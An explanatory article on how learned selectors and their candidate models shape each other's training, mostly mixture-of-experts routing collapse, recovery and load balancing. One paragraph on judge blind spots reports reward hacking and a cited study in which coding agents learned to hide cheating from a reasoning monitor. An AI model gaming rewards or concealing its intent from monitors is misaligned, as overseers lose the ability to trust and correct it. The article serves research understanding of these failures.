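# Co-adaptation between a learned selector and the models it chooses among

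## How a selector and its models shape each other's training

Many machine-learning systems contain several models and a learned component, the *selector*, that decides which of them to use. The models, experts, agents or learning algorithms it chooses among are its *candidates*. A *router* is a selector that chooses before any candidate has produced an answer. For example, the software behind a bank's help line may read a customer's message and pass it to a model for card payments or to one for mortgages. A *judge* is a selector that chooses after the candidates have answered. A writing assistant, for instance, may draft two versions of an email, score both, and show the user only the higher-scoring one.

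If the candidates never change, the selector has an ordinary learning problem. It gathers results, estimates which candidate does best on which inputs, and improves with more data. When the candidates learn too, neither side has a fixed problem. The mortgage model trains on the questions the router sends it, and as it improves, the router's estimates go out of date. *Co-adaptation* is this process of selector and candidates each learning in response to the other's changes.

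### Two feedback loops

In the *allocation loop*, the router's choices determine how much training data each candidate receives. A router may send one candidate slightly more inputs than the others, perhaps only because of random starting values. That candidate improves by training on them, and its better results lead the router to send it even more. The other candidates receive less data and improve less. If this continues, it ends in *collapse*, where the router sends nearly everything to a few candidates and the rest stop learning. Collapse is a well-known problem in the gating networks of large language models.

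Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters*, work out the loop for two experts that share one underlying network. The router gives expert 1 the weight p and expert 2 the weight 1 − p, so the loss of the whole system is

L = p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the two experts. The training signal from expert 1 carries the factor p, so the expert with the larger weight improves faster. The router's score for expert 1 moves in proportion to p(1 − p)(L₂ − L₁), which is positive whenever expert 1 has the lower loss. Weight therefore flows to the expert that is ahead, and the extra weight puts it further ahead, until p approaches 0 or 1. The loop weakens if each expert is better on a different kind of input, because L₂ − L₁ then changes sign from one input to the next.

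Sending each candidate its own kind of input can also cause *over-specialisation*, where a candidate becomes good on the inputs it receives and poor on all others. A mortgage model that receives only mortgage questions may lose whatever skill it had with card payments. The damage stays hidden as long as the router sends it only mortgage questions.

The *timescale ratio*, which is how fast the selector learns relative to the candidates, also matters. A selector that learns much faster can settle on a choice before it has any useful evidence. *VER* (2025), on a vision system for robots, describes a small router that feeds a large, randomly initialised control network. The router adapts faster than the network, so early random fluctuations fix it on an essentially arbitrary set of experts. The other experts then get only weak, indirect updates, and the router's choice is difficult to change.

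In the *incentive loop*, candidates learn whatever makes the selector choose them, which may or may not be doing the task well. Suppose the judge in the writing assistant gives slightly higher scores to emails with a long, courteous opening. Drafts with such openings win more often, so training makes them more common. The openings eventually grow longer than any in the judge's training examples, which makes its scores for these emails unreliable. A *blind spot* is a kind of output that the selector scores too highly.

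Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute a judge's blind spots to compression. The judge has to reduce truthfulness, tone, safety and other qualities to a single score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score, and training pushes the candidate towards whichever is easier to produce. The candidate keeps adapting after the judge is repaired, because its next round of training runs against the repaired judge. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues on coding agents, in which a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning caught many cases of cheating. Once the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, agents could learn to keep cheating without revealing the intention in their reasoning.

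### Two models and one selector

The allocation loop can trap even a selector that measures accuracy perfectly. Suppose model A answers 60% of queries correctly and no longer learns, while model B starts at 50% and gains 0.2 percentage points with every query it receives, up to a maximum of 80%. A selector that always picks the current best model sends every query to A, so B stays at 50% and the selector's ranking remains correct.

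If the selector sends its queries to B instead, B needs 50 queries to reach 60%. Over those queries its shortfall against A shrinks steadily from 10 points to zero, an average of 5 points, so the trial yields about 2.5 fewer correct answers than A would have. After another 100 queries B is at 80%, and from then on it is 20 points more accurate than A would have been.

| Queries sent to B | B's accuracy | Correct answers gained or lost, compared with using A throughout |
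|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | −1.6 |
| 50 | 60% | −2.5 |
| 100 | 70% | 0 |
| 150 | 80% | +7.5 |
| 1,000 | 80% | +177.5 |

Trying B and stopping too early is worse than not trying it at all. If the selector stops after 20 queries, it has lost 1.6 correct answers and B is still behind, at 54%. Ranking the models by their average accuracy over all past queries also understates B's improvement, because B's average reaches 60% only after 100 queries, when its actual accuracy is already 70%.

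The trap is worse if A can learn too. Suppose A gains 0.2 points per query up to the same ceiling of 80%. After 100 queries, A is at 80% and B, unused, is still at 50%. Bringing B up to A's level would now take 150 queries and lose about 22.5 correct answers, nine times as many as before. B could make up for that loss only if it eventually beat A on some part of the traffic.

### Equilibrium, gradient dynamics and potential functions

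An *equilibrium* is a state in which no learner can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In the first version of the example, sending everything to A is an equilibrium. If the selector alone switches to B, accuracy immediately drops from 60% to 50%, and B can't improve on its own because it receives no queries to learn from. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily the best outcome, so a system can stay at 60% even when it could reach 80%.

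Most of these systems learn by gradient descent. Each learner computes how small changes to its own parameters would affect its own loss, then takes a small step in the direction that lowers it. *Gradient dynamics* are the paths that the selector and candidate models follow when they all do this at the same time. Each learner computes its step as if the others were fixed, so a step that should lower its loss may raise it once the others have moved.

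Such paths need not end at an equilibrium. *Cycling* occurs when the selector and candidates keep changing in response to each other and return to earlier states without settling, as can happen between a generator and a learned judge. Cycling is impossible if the system has a *potential function*, a single quantity that every learner's update lowers, because returning to an earlier state would require raising it again. With large steps or noisy estimates, however, an update can fail to lower the potential, and cycling is no longer ruled out.

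### Three reward structures

Whether a potential function exists depends largely on what each side gains from the other's success.

Under a *common reward*, selector and candidates train on the same measure of success, such as the share of questions the whole system answers correctly. The shared error rate then serves as the potential function. *Bridging the Capability Gap* (2025) applies this reasoning to a pair of language-model agents, one that plans subgoals and one that turns them into tool calls. In its argument, updating either agent while the other stays fixed cannot lower the expected reward, so alternating the updates converges. However, the planner trains on a stand-in for the reward, based on how predictable the correct tool calls become given its plan, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that improving the stand-in also improves performance on the task.

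When the selector and its models share a reward, we should therefore expect their training to settle, with collapse as the main danger. Zhang's (2026) survey of language-model teams, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists several recurring failures, including one where the orchestrator routes nearly every task to one agent that happens to be slightly above average. The survey found no general fix.

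With *opposed rewards*, the judge gains what the candidate loses. For example, a judge may be rewarded for telling machine-written text from human text, and the candidate for passing as human. Each has an incentive to find the other's weaknesses, which makes a lasting blind spot less likely, but they have no shared quantity to minimize, so training can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who keeps countering the opponent's latest habit moves from rock to paper to scissors and back again, although the only equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that for suitable learning rules, strategies averaged over time converge to an equilibrium both in games with a potential function and in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. However,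 developers usually deploy the latest version of a model, which may still be cycling.

*Reward for agreement* is the riskiest arrangement. The selector and candidates both score well when the selector approves, or when its decision is easy to get right, whether or not any candidate has done the task. Here too there may be a potential function, the amount of disagreement, and training may settle smoothly into agreement, but theselector and candidates can agree on a mistake.

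Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, studied a method that trains a language model on mathematics without an answer key. The model produces many solutions to a problem, and the method treats the most frequent answer as correct and rewards the solutions that match it. Early in training, even a wrong majority answer does limited harm. If 16 of 64 solutions share one wrong answer and the other 48 scatter over different wrong answers, the method wrongly rewards the 16 but rightly withholds reward from the 48. Rewarding agreement makes the solutions more alike, which removes this protection. Once 60 of the 64 give the same wrong answer, the method scores only the other four correctly. In the experiment, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the accuracy of the majority answers stalled near 70%. Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap.

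### Telling co-adaptation from parallel improvement

When a selector and its candidates both improve during training, that is weak evidence that they affect each other, because each could improve just by seeing more data. Pan and colleagues nevertheless interpret gains of this kind as confirmation that generating and verifying "genuinely co-evolve". They trained their model to verify its own solutions as well as generate them, and its verification accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 55.8% to 81.2%.

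A *freezing test* is more informative. The experimenter stops one side from learning, trains the other as before, and compares the result with joint training. Pan and colleagues also ran this test. First-attempt accuracy on the same problems was 64.6% with the verifier frozen, 69.0% with both roles learning, and 65.1% with the older method that relies on majority voting alone. The verifier's learning helped the generator, but both roles belong to one model, so some of the gain may come from extra training of shared parameters. A stricter version would fully train the verifier, freeze it, and then train the generator against it. If the generator did as well as in joint training, the benefit would come from having a good verifier rather than from the two roles adjusting to each other.

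Freezing tests have given mixed results. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a main agent that hands research tasks to subagents, and observed that the roles "shape each other's training data". On a benchmark of hard web searches, the system scored 72.50% before reinforcement learning. Training only the main agent lowered the score to 70.39%. Training both on the team's result gave 71.00%, and training both with a filter that withheld undeserved credit or blame from individual subagents gave 73.49%. Training the subagents as well as the main agent therefore added 0.61 points, too small a difference to support a firm conclusion, and the filter added another 2.49.

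The two roles affected each other, partly for the worse, in ways that accuracy alone does not measure. When both learned from the team's result, an outside judge rated 21.15% of subagent reports helpful, compared with 27.42% when the subagents were frozen. However, the longest chain of search steps per question shortened from about 422 to 323.

*Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) studies route planning for many agents at once. It reports that a router generally gained more from supervised training when its experts were frozen than when they trained alongside it. The best method trained the router first, then trained both the router and the experts with reinforcement learning.

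A freezing test can also mislead researchers about causes. Phan and colleagues froze the network shared by router and experts in a forecasting system and measured routing entropy, which is 0 when one expert receives every input and about 1.61 when all five receive equal shares. On one dataset, entropy was 0.63 with the network frozen and 0.00 when its last four layers could learn. The collapse also depended on a step that strips each input of its average level and spread. When they switched that step off and kept the four layers learning, entropy rose to 1.32. The step had removed information the router needed to tell inputs apart, and joint training worsened the resulting imbalance until one expert received everything.

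The *cross-pairing test* is used to detect private conventions between a selector and its candidates. The experimenter repeats the training with different random starting values, then pairs the selector from one run with the candidates from another. If performance drops, the original partners had adjusted to each other's peculiarities. The test comes from research on game-playing agents, where Lanctot and colleagues computed the proportional loss as (D − O)/D, where D is the average reward for partners from the same run and O is the average for partners from different runs. In a laser-tag game on a small map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34%. On a larger map, the loss reached 72%. In an apple-gathering game that needs no coordination, the loss was 0.3%.

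*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) calls such pairings *cross-play* and recommends them as an easy way to gauge whether agents could work with strangers. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examined whether runs of the same program differ enough for this purpose. It compared eleven implementations and found that agents coordinated equally well with partners from their own implementation and from others, though it warns that a handful of unusual runs can distort the result. Cross-play does not always lower performance. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from separate runs did about as well together as drivers from the same run.

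Cross-pairing cannot reveal a mistake that every run makes. If all the judges start from the same pretrained model, they may share a blind spot, and candidates that exploit it will score well with any of them. Detecting this requires an *anchor*, a source of feedback that the joint training cannot change, such as test results or a judge kept out of training. In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026), a model learns both to write code and to write tests that expose faulty code, and the anchor is a set of known-correct tests against which programs are judged. Removing the test-writing role lowered the average score over five coding benchmarks from 35.94 to 33.51.

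## Mixture-of-experts models: how routing collapses and recovers

Many of today's large language models contain an allocation loop in their layers. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In a dense Transformer, the standard design, each layer has one feed-forward network that handles every token. A *mixture-of-experts* layer has several such networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of these candidates for each token. The router and experts usually train together on a common reward, which is how accurately the model predicts the next token.

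### Gating scores and top-k choice

Suppose a layer has N experts, E₁ to E_N, and a token arrives as a vector x. The router computes a score s_i for each expert, usually by multiplying x by a learned matrix. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(s_i/T) / [exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(s_N/T)].

The temperature T controls how strongly a lead in score affects the shares. With two experts and T = 1, a lead of 1 splits the shares 73% to 27%, and a lead of 3 splits them 95% to 5%. In the *top-k* step, the router keeps only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by their shares. It does not run the other experts on that token.

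*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the design to a 1991 paper by Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton. Their gating network weighted the outputs of several local experts according to the input, so different experts came to fit different regions of the input space. Every expert usually took part in every answer, so doubling the number of experts roughly doubled the computation. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues applied noisy top-k choice to very large networks. The number of parameters could then grow with the number of experts, while the computation per token grew only with k. The recent model Kimi K2 has 384 experts in its routed layers and uses 8 of them per token, so about 33 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters are active at a time.

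With top-k selection, an expert also receives no training signal from tokens it isn't chosen for, whereas in the 1991 design even a neglected expert received a weak signal from every input. Li notes that rarely chosen experts may go untrained for a long time. A tiny change in two nearly equal scores can also abruptly replace one expert with another.

Collapse concerns the total load on each expert, so very uneven shares for a single token don't indicate it. The router may give nearly all the weight to one expert for a token from a Python program and to another for a token from a French novel, while the total load stays even. In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) therefore distinguish concentration on individual inputs from imbalance in total use.

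### A two-expert model of collapse

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, works out how strong the allocation loop must be before balance fails. The model leaves out the inputs and the experts' own parameters, and follows only two scores, r₁ and r₂. At each step the router picks an expert at random according to the softmax shares. The scores then change by

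Δr_i = η(a·c_i − γr_i + b_i),

where c_i is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the other, and η is a small step size. The chosen expert's score gains in proportion to a, both scores decay at rate γ, and b_i is a constant bias in favour of expert i. The constant a stands for the strength of the allocation loop as a whole.

With small steps the randomness averages out, and each score follows dr_i/dt = a·p_i − γr_i + b_i. Only the lead y = r₁ − r₂ affects the shares, and for two experts p₁ − p₂ = tanh(y/2T). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

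dy/dt = a·tanh(y/2T) − γy + h,

where h = b₁ − b₂ is the net bias towards expert 1.

When h = 0, a small lead y changes at the rate (a/2T − γ)y, because tanh(y/2T) is close to y/2T. If a is below 2γT, decay removes the lead faster than reinforcement builds it, and the router returns to an even split. If a is above 2γT, the lead grows until one expert has most of the tokens, and then stops because the tanh term levels off while decay keeps increasing. The even split is unstable in this case, and there are two stable states, one favouring each expert. The change at a = 2γT is a *pitchfork bifurcation*, named after its diagram, in which one branch splits into three.

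With γ = 0.1 and T = 1, the threshold is 0.2. The table follows from Kiselev's equations.

| Reinforcement a | Load at which the router settles | Opposing bias needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 50% to 50% | none |
| 0.21 | 69% to 31% | 0.0015 |
| 0.30 | 93% to 7% | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 98% to 2% | 0.11 |

The last column reflects *hysteresis*, which means that a system's state depends on its history as well as its present conditions. Suppose a = 0.3 and expert 1 has 93% of the load. A slowly growing bias towards expert 2 has little effect at first, and expert 1 still has about 79% when the bias reaches 0.04. Just beyond that point, the state favouring expert 1 disappears and its load drops to about 4%. Removing the bias does not restore the earlier state, and the router settles at 93% for expert 2. A bias of 0.02 would decide the outcome if the router started from an even split, but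 it is too small to shift most of the load away from an expert that already has it.

The equation for y has a potential function, so the lead can't cycle. Below the threshold, the potential has one valley, at the even split. Above the threshold, it has two, and a strong enough bias removes one of them.

For N experts, the balanced state becomes unstable at a = NγT. The threshold rises with N because a small lead in score changes an expert's share by only about 1/N as much as the lead. This result covers only small disturbances, and Kiselev warns that it does not replace a full analysis. With eight experts, γ = 0.1 and T = 1, the threshold is 0.8, but at a = 0.5 the same equations also have a stable state in which one expert takes about 94% of the load. A layer that starts out balanced at a = 0.5 would therefore stay balanced unless some early accident pushed it far enough to collapse, after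 which it would stay collapsed.

Breaking the symmetry between experts can also be useful. Kiselev cites 1996 work in which Kang and Oh found that experts trained on few examples all play the same role, and that past a critical number of examples the gating network divides the inputs among them. The two-expert model can't represent this division because it has no inputs.

Kiselev simulated the update rule directly, and the results followed the equations fairly closely. Hysteresis widened as *a* increased, about as predicted. Collapse appeared only at temperatures somewhat below the predicted limit of *a*/(2γ), because an imbalance near the threshold grows too slowly to show up in a short run.

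Kiselev also trained some small mixtures. In one, two experts that could each fit only a straight line had to learn a function made of two nearly straight pieces. With little outside bias, the router learned to divide the inputs near the break and used both experts. A large bias sent every input to one expert, and the error rose. In another, two small experts, each with only four hidden units, classified handwritten digits. As the bias grew, the load became more uneven and test accuracy fell, averaged over five random starts. Adding a penalty for uneven load kept the load more even and prevented a similar drop in accuracy.

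These experiments show that collapse hurts performance when no single expert can do the whole task. They give weaker support to the idea that the loop starts collapse by itself, because in both cases an outside bias pushed the router toward collapse. Kiselev also did not estimate a or γ for any trained model, so it is unclear which side of the threshold a real language model is on. In the small models that chose a single expert per input, some routers reached states from which recovery was almost impossible, which is worse than the hysteresis in the equations.

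### Why a neglected expert is slow to return

A neglected expert may later become useful, for instance because the data changes or because the favoured experts are poor at some inputs. Xu, Deng and Zeng study how long the router then takes to give it a larger share. They assume ordinary gradient descent on the router's scores, and find that softmax slows recovery twice. As in Phan and colleagues' two-expert example, the gradient on an expert's score is roughly proportional to its share p when p is small. A given change in the score then changes the share by an amount that is again roughly proportional to p. For two experts the result is

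dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²·Δg,

where Δg is the neglected expert's advantage, meaning how much the loss would fall per unit of weight moved to it. At p = 0.5 the share grows at 0.125Δg. At p = 0.01 it grows at about 0.0002Δg, some 640 times more slowly, although the expert's advantage is the same.

Xu, Deng and Zeng compare this with two other ways of updating the shares. One, known as replicator dynamics, has a single factor of p, and the other moves the shares directly. The table gives the time each takes to raise an expert to a 5% share when Δg stays at 1, calculated from their formulas.

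| Starting share | Gradient descent on scores | Replicator dynamics | Direct descent on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 1.7 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 494 | 4.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 4,996 | 6.3 | 0.10 |

With gradient descent on scores, recovery takes about ten times longer when the starting share is ten times smaller, which is a *power law*. With replicator dynamics, the same reduction adds only about 2.3 units of time, so recovery time is *logarithmic* in the starting share. The expert is equally useful in all three columns, so the differences come entirely from the update rule.

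With three or more experts, gradient descent on scores can also produce logarithmic recovery. If x is the neglected expert's share, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)²·Γ, with Γ = Λ + x(1 + ‖w‖²)Δ.

Here w contains each other expert's fraction of the remaining weight, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of those fractions, and Δ is the neglected expert's advantage over the other experts' weighted average. Λ measures whether the experts with the most weight are also those whose use increases the loss most.

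For example, suppose neglected expert C has a tiny share of the weight, and expert A has 80% of the rest and expert B has 20%. C is exactly as good as the weighted average of A and B, so Δ = 0. If moving weight from B to A raises the loss by 1 per unit of weight, then Λ = 0.096. The router lowers A's score, softmax shifts weight from A to the other experts, and C's share grows by nearly 10% per unit of time. If A is better than B by the same amount, Λ = −0.096 and C's share shrinks at that rate. C's recovery therefore depends partly on which of the other two experts is better.

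If Γ stays near a positive constant, the share grows exponentially and recovery time is logarithmic. If Γ shrinks in proportion to x, recovery time follows the power law in the first column of the table. More generally, if Γ shrinks like x^α, with α > 0, recovery time grows like 1/ε^α, where ε is the starting share. These results require Γ to follow the same pattern all the way to the recovery threshold. Xu, Deng and Zeng confirmed the formulas numerically on equations they constructed to meet this condition. They leave measuring Γ in naturally trained models to future work, so neither regime is established for language models.

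### Fixed and adapting experts

In the analysis so far, the experts' outputs have not responded to the router. Xu, Deng and Zeng also analyse the case where they do, using a simplified layer in which each expert is an output vector and all inputs share one target.

In one of their examples, three experts output the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target is (0.35, −0.20). The target lies below the triangle these points form, so no weighted average of the experts' outputs can reach it. The closest average gives 65% to expert 1, 35% to expert 2 and nothing to expert 3. If the experts are fixed, the router moves towards this mixture and expert 3's share tends to zero. In a simulation that started from equal shares, expert 3's share had fallen to 0.16% by time 2,000.

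If the experts can learn, however slowly, they instead move until their combined output reaches the target. The flow ends in the *interior*, meaning that every expert keeps a positive share. This happens because the remaining error drives both the experts and the router. As the experts reduce the error, the pressure to remove weight from expert 3 fades quickly enough that expert 3's score falls only a finite distance.

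Concentration can still last a long time. Let η now be the experts' learning rate divided by the router's. Over any fixed period, the shares differ from the path they would follow with fixed experts by at most an amount proportional to η. If the experts learn slowly, the router therefore reduces expert 3's share almost to zero long before the experts have changed enough to counteract this.

The final share can also be too small to matter. The theorem guarantees a minimum, but that minimum shrinks exponentially as the experts slow down. For the triangle with η = 0.1, the minimum is less than 10⁻³⁶, though the actual share may be far larger.

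The result depends on the experts sharing a single target and all contributing to the output. In a top-k layer, an expert that drops out of the top k for a token gets no gradient from that token, so training the experts alone may not be enough to get it selected again.

### A recovery experiment in a Transformer

Xu, Deng and Zeng also studied recovery in a small language model with about 50 to 55 million parameters. It had six layers with eight experts each and used the top two experts for each token. They trained it on news articles in several categories, with no penalty for uneven load. After 29,950 steps, they suppressed one relatively little-used expert in each of the four middle layers for another 1,024 steps. They then adjusted each suppressed expert's score so that its average share was 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 4%.

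From each of these states, they trained two copies of the model on the same data in the same order. One copy trained normally. In the other, they changed the router's gradient for the news category in which the suppressed expert had the largest share, so that this expert and a stronger competitor received the same update from that category. The router could then no longer learn from those articles to prefer one of the two over the other. An expert counted as recovered when its average share was at least 5% at two consecutive checks, 64 steps apart.

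| Starting share | Recovered within 1,024 steps, normal training | Recovered within 1,024 steps, altered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 23.4% | 17.2% |
| 2% | 57.8% | 39.1% |
| 4% | 85.9% | 81.3% |

The table covers 16 random seeds in which experts could take any number of tokens. The average recovery time was 796 steps with normal training and 840 with the altered gradient, counting each unrecovered expert as 1,024 steps. The 44-step difference had a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 58. In eight more seeds with a cap on tokens per expert, the difference was 59 steps, with an interval of 40 to 81.

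Each pair of runs shared its starting state and data, so the delay is good evidence that the router uses differences between kinds of text to bring an expert back. But the effect is modest, and more than a third of the suppressed experts still recovered without that signal from one category. The altered gradient was smaller and had a different direction, and Xu, Deng and Zeng note that a control with a gradient of equal size would help separate the two effects. They chose average recovery time as a measure only after seeing the runs.

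The experiment does not test the power law. Experts that started lower recovered less often, but any gradual process would produce that pattern, since they had further to go.

### How often tokens change experts

A router can keep the total load steady while moving individual tokens from one expert to another, so that each expert trains on a changing set of tokens. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these changes in models with 80 million active parameters and 64 experts per layer. They passed the same 16,384 tokens through versions of a model saved 200 training steps apart and counted how many tokens kept the same highest-scoring expert from one version to the next.

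Between the untrained model and step 200, agreement was at chance, about 1 in 64. By step 400, a tenth of the way through training, it had reached 60%. It stayed above 90% for the second half of training and ended above 95%. Other model sizes and numbers of experts gave similar curves.

*Grouter* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes routing as much less stable. It argues that early fluctuations make experts chase a "moving target" and keep them from specialising. The disagreement is partly about measurement, because the paper counts a token's routing as unchanged only if its whole set of chosen experts stays the same. Routing in its 550-million-parameter model fluctuated strongly at first and settled later, the same pattern that Jha and colleagues found.

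Xu, Hu and colleagues briefly replaced the router's choices with random ones at different points in training to see how far the experts had come to depend on it. Random routing did little damage after 1,000 steps but caused sharp increases in the loss later in training, by which time the experts had over-specialised on the tokens they usually received.

Their remedy is to remove co-adaptation from training. They train a small separate network to imitate the router of a finished model, such as the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, then freeze it and use it as the router for a new model. The new model reached the same validation loss as ordinary joint training with 23.3% of the data. This is weaker evidence against training router and experts together than it looks, because the frozen router also carries over what a much larger model had learned about dividing text. A stable router without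 that knowledge, which always sent each token to the same preassigned expert regardless of context, did less well, and training gradients still fluctuated considerably.

*Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) describes two earlier methods that froze the router without a finished model to copy from. StableMoE (2022) trains a small router alongside the model, then locks the assignments for the rest of training. SMoE-Dropout (2023) starts with a random router and never trains it. Xu, Hu and colleagues object that StableMoE's small router has to copy a router that is still changing.

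Early stability may also be harmful. If a token's expert hardly changes after the first tenth of training, each expert keeps training on the same slice of the data. Jha and colleagues suspected that this would cause problems when developers repeat data because they have run out of new text. In their smallest models, performance began to degrade at 4 repetitions for mixtures and at 8 for dense models. Mixtures were still better than dense models overall at 16 repetitions but worse at 32. Repetition also made individual experts harder to replace. Going from no repetition to 32 passes multiplied the damage from removing one expert by 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by 2.3 in models with 128.

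However, fixed routing does not seem to be the main cause of the overfitting. Adding noise to the router's inputs had no clear effect, whereas *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced overfitting considerably. Jha and colleagues conclude that the overfitting comes mainly from what each expert learns from its slice of the data.

### Routing under reinforcement learning

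After this initial training, developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics, the program can compare each result with a known solution, which serves as an anchor. Even so, reward and accuracy sometimes fall sharply when mixture-of-experts models are trained this way. Researchers also call this collapse, but here the whole training run fails, and the router need not favour a few experts.

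Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain why routing adds to the risk. Developers usually generate answers with one program and compute the training updates with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so the same model gives slightly different probabilities in each. The difference is usually small in a dense model, but in a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can change which of two nearly tied experts the router picks and so send a token through different parameters. Delay can also change the router's choice. Developers often split a large batch of answers into several updates, and by the last update the router may no longer pick the experts that produced the answers.

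A common remedy is *routing replay*, which records the experts chosen earlier and forces the same choice during the update. Zheng and colleagues tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model with 4,096 mathematics problems. With one update per batch, replay did not help, and a standard correction for the difference in token probabilities was enough to keep training stable. With two or four updates per batch, training broke down early unless they used both replay and a limit on how far updates could push a token's probability. Replaying the experts that the training program would have chosen before the first update worked better with two updates per batch, but replaying those chosen by the program that generated the answers worked better with four or eight.

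Replay adds stability by partly freezing the router, which interferes with the router's learning. In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that if the current router would choose an expert missing from the record, the token provides no direct gradient to that expert or to its score in that layer, so the router can't learn from that token whether its new choice is an improvement. *PR2* (2026) raises the same concern about experts that later router updates would activate. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tested two kinds of replay and found that one significantly limited the router's ability to adapt.

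Jin and colleagues propose leaving the router unconstrained and discarding the answers where its choices changed most between generation and training. For each answer, they calculate each expert's share of the selections in each layer, once during generation and once during training. The drift score is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares, averaged over layers. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets of experts do not overlap. Among answers of similar length, they drop the 8% with the highest scores. The score can miss some changes, because two tokens that swap experts do not change the shares.

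They tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using answers that could come from earlier versions of the model. Without any correction, reward fell sharply after about 100 steps and eventually became negative, and answers shrank from roughly 6,000 tokens to 2,000. The table shows the best accuracy during training, averaged over the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions.

| Method | Average best accuracy |
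|---|---|
| No correction | 57.1% |
| Correction of token probabilities | 59.9% |
| Routing replay | 60.9% |
| Correction of token probabilities and drift filter | 65.4% |

The filter improved accuracy on these problems, though replay scored slightly higher on a set of logic puzzles (53.9% against 53.0%). The experiment gives less support to the idea that changes in routing caused the breakdown, because correcting token probabilities prevented it without using any information about experts. Comparing the filter with discarding a random 8% of answers would show how much of its gain comes from measuring the router's choices.

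## Mixture-of-experts models: what load balancing changes

To keep all the experts in use, developers usually even out the load during pre-training by adding either a penalty on uneven load or a small adjustable bias to each expert's score. The two methods affect the router differently, but neither measures how well an expert handles the tokens it receives.

### Two ways to even out the load

The penalty, known as the *auxiliary loss*, is a multiple of

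N·(f₁P₁ + … + f_N·P_N),

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of the batch's assignments that go to expert i, and P_i is the average softmax share that the router gives expert i. The sum is 1 when load and probabilities are both even, and it rises when the busiest experts also have the highest probabilities. *Switch Transformers* (2021) multiplies it by 0.01, a value its developers chose after trying powers of ten from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The load f_i has no gradient because it comes from the top-k step, so training can lower the penalty only by changing the probabilities.

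The *loss-free* method comes from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Each expert has a bias b_i, which the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top k, but not when it weights the outputs. After each batch the bias changes by a fixed step u, typically 0.001:

b_i ← b_i + u·sign(1/N − f_i).

Suppose a router sends each of 100 tokens to one of four experts. The table shows how each method responds. The fourth column gives the push on the scores of a token whose probabilities match the batch averages, leaving out the coefficient and learning rate.

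| Expert | Tokens received | Average probability | Push from the auxiliary loss | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 0.40 | −0.36 | −0.001 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.28 | +0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.20 | +0.14 | +0.001 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.12 | +0.13 | +0.001 |

The penalty's sum here is 1.304. Expert 4 has a third of expert 3's load but gets a slightly weaker push from the penalty, because softmax scales each push by the expert's own probability. The bias update isn't scaled this way, but it raises experts 3 and 4 equally, however far each is below its target. If a token's highest score is for expert 1 and its second highest, 0.031 lower, is for expert 4, 16 batches like this one would switch it to expert 4.

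*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) derives the bias rule from an assignment problem in which every expert has a target load. The biases make the router less likely to choose crowded experts and more likely to choose idle ones. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* reports that small bias updates leave the load uneven early in training, and large ones worsen the balance later.

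In Kiselev's two-expert model, balancing can weaken the reinforcement of the chosen expert, speed up the decay of scores or raise the temperature, each of which moves the router away from collapse. In a small simulation with one expert per input and a fixed outside bias, weak balancing penalties barely changed the load, but beyond a certain strength, both the imbalance and the prediction error fell substantially.

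A low auxiliary loss does not guarantee an even load. If the router gives every token the probabilities 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, it sends every token to expert 1. This is complete collapse, yet the sum is only 1.04, lower than for the far more even batch in the table. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch token gerrymandering. It recommends tracking the load the router assigns before any cap on tokens per expert is applied, along with the number of experts the router never selects.

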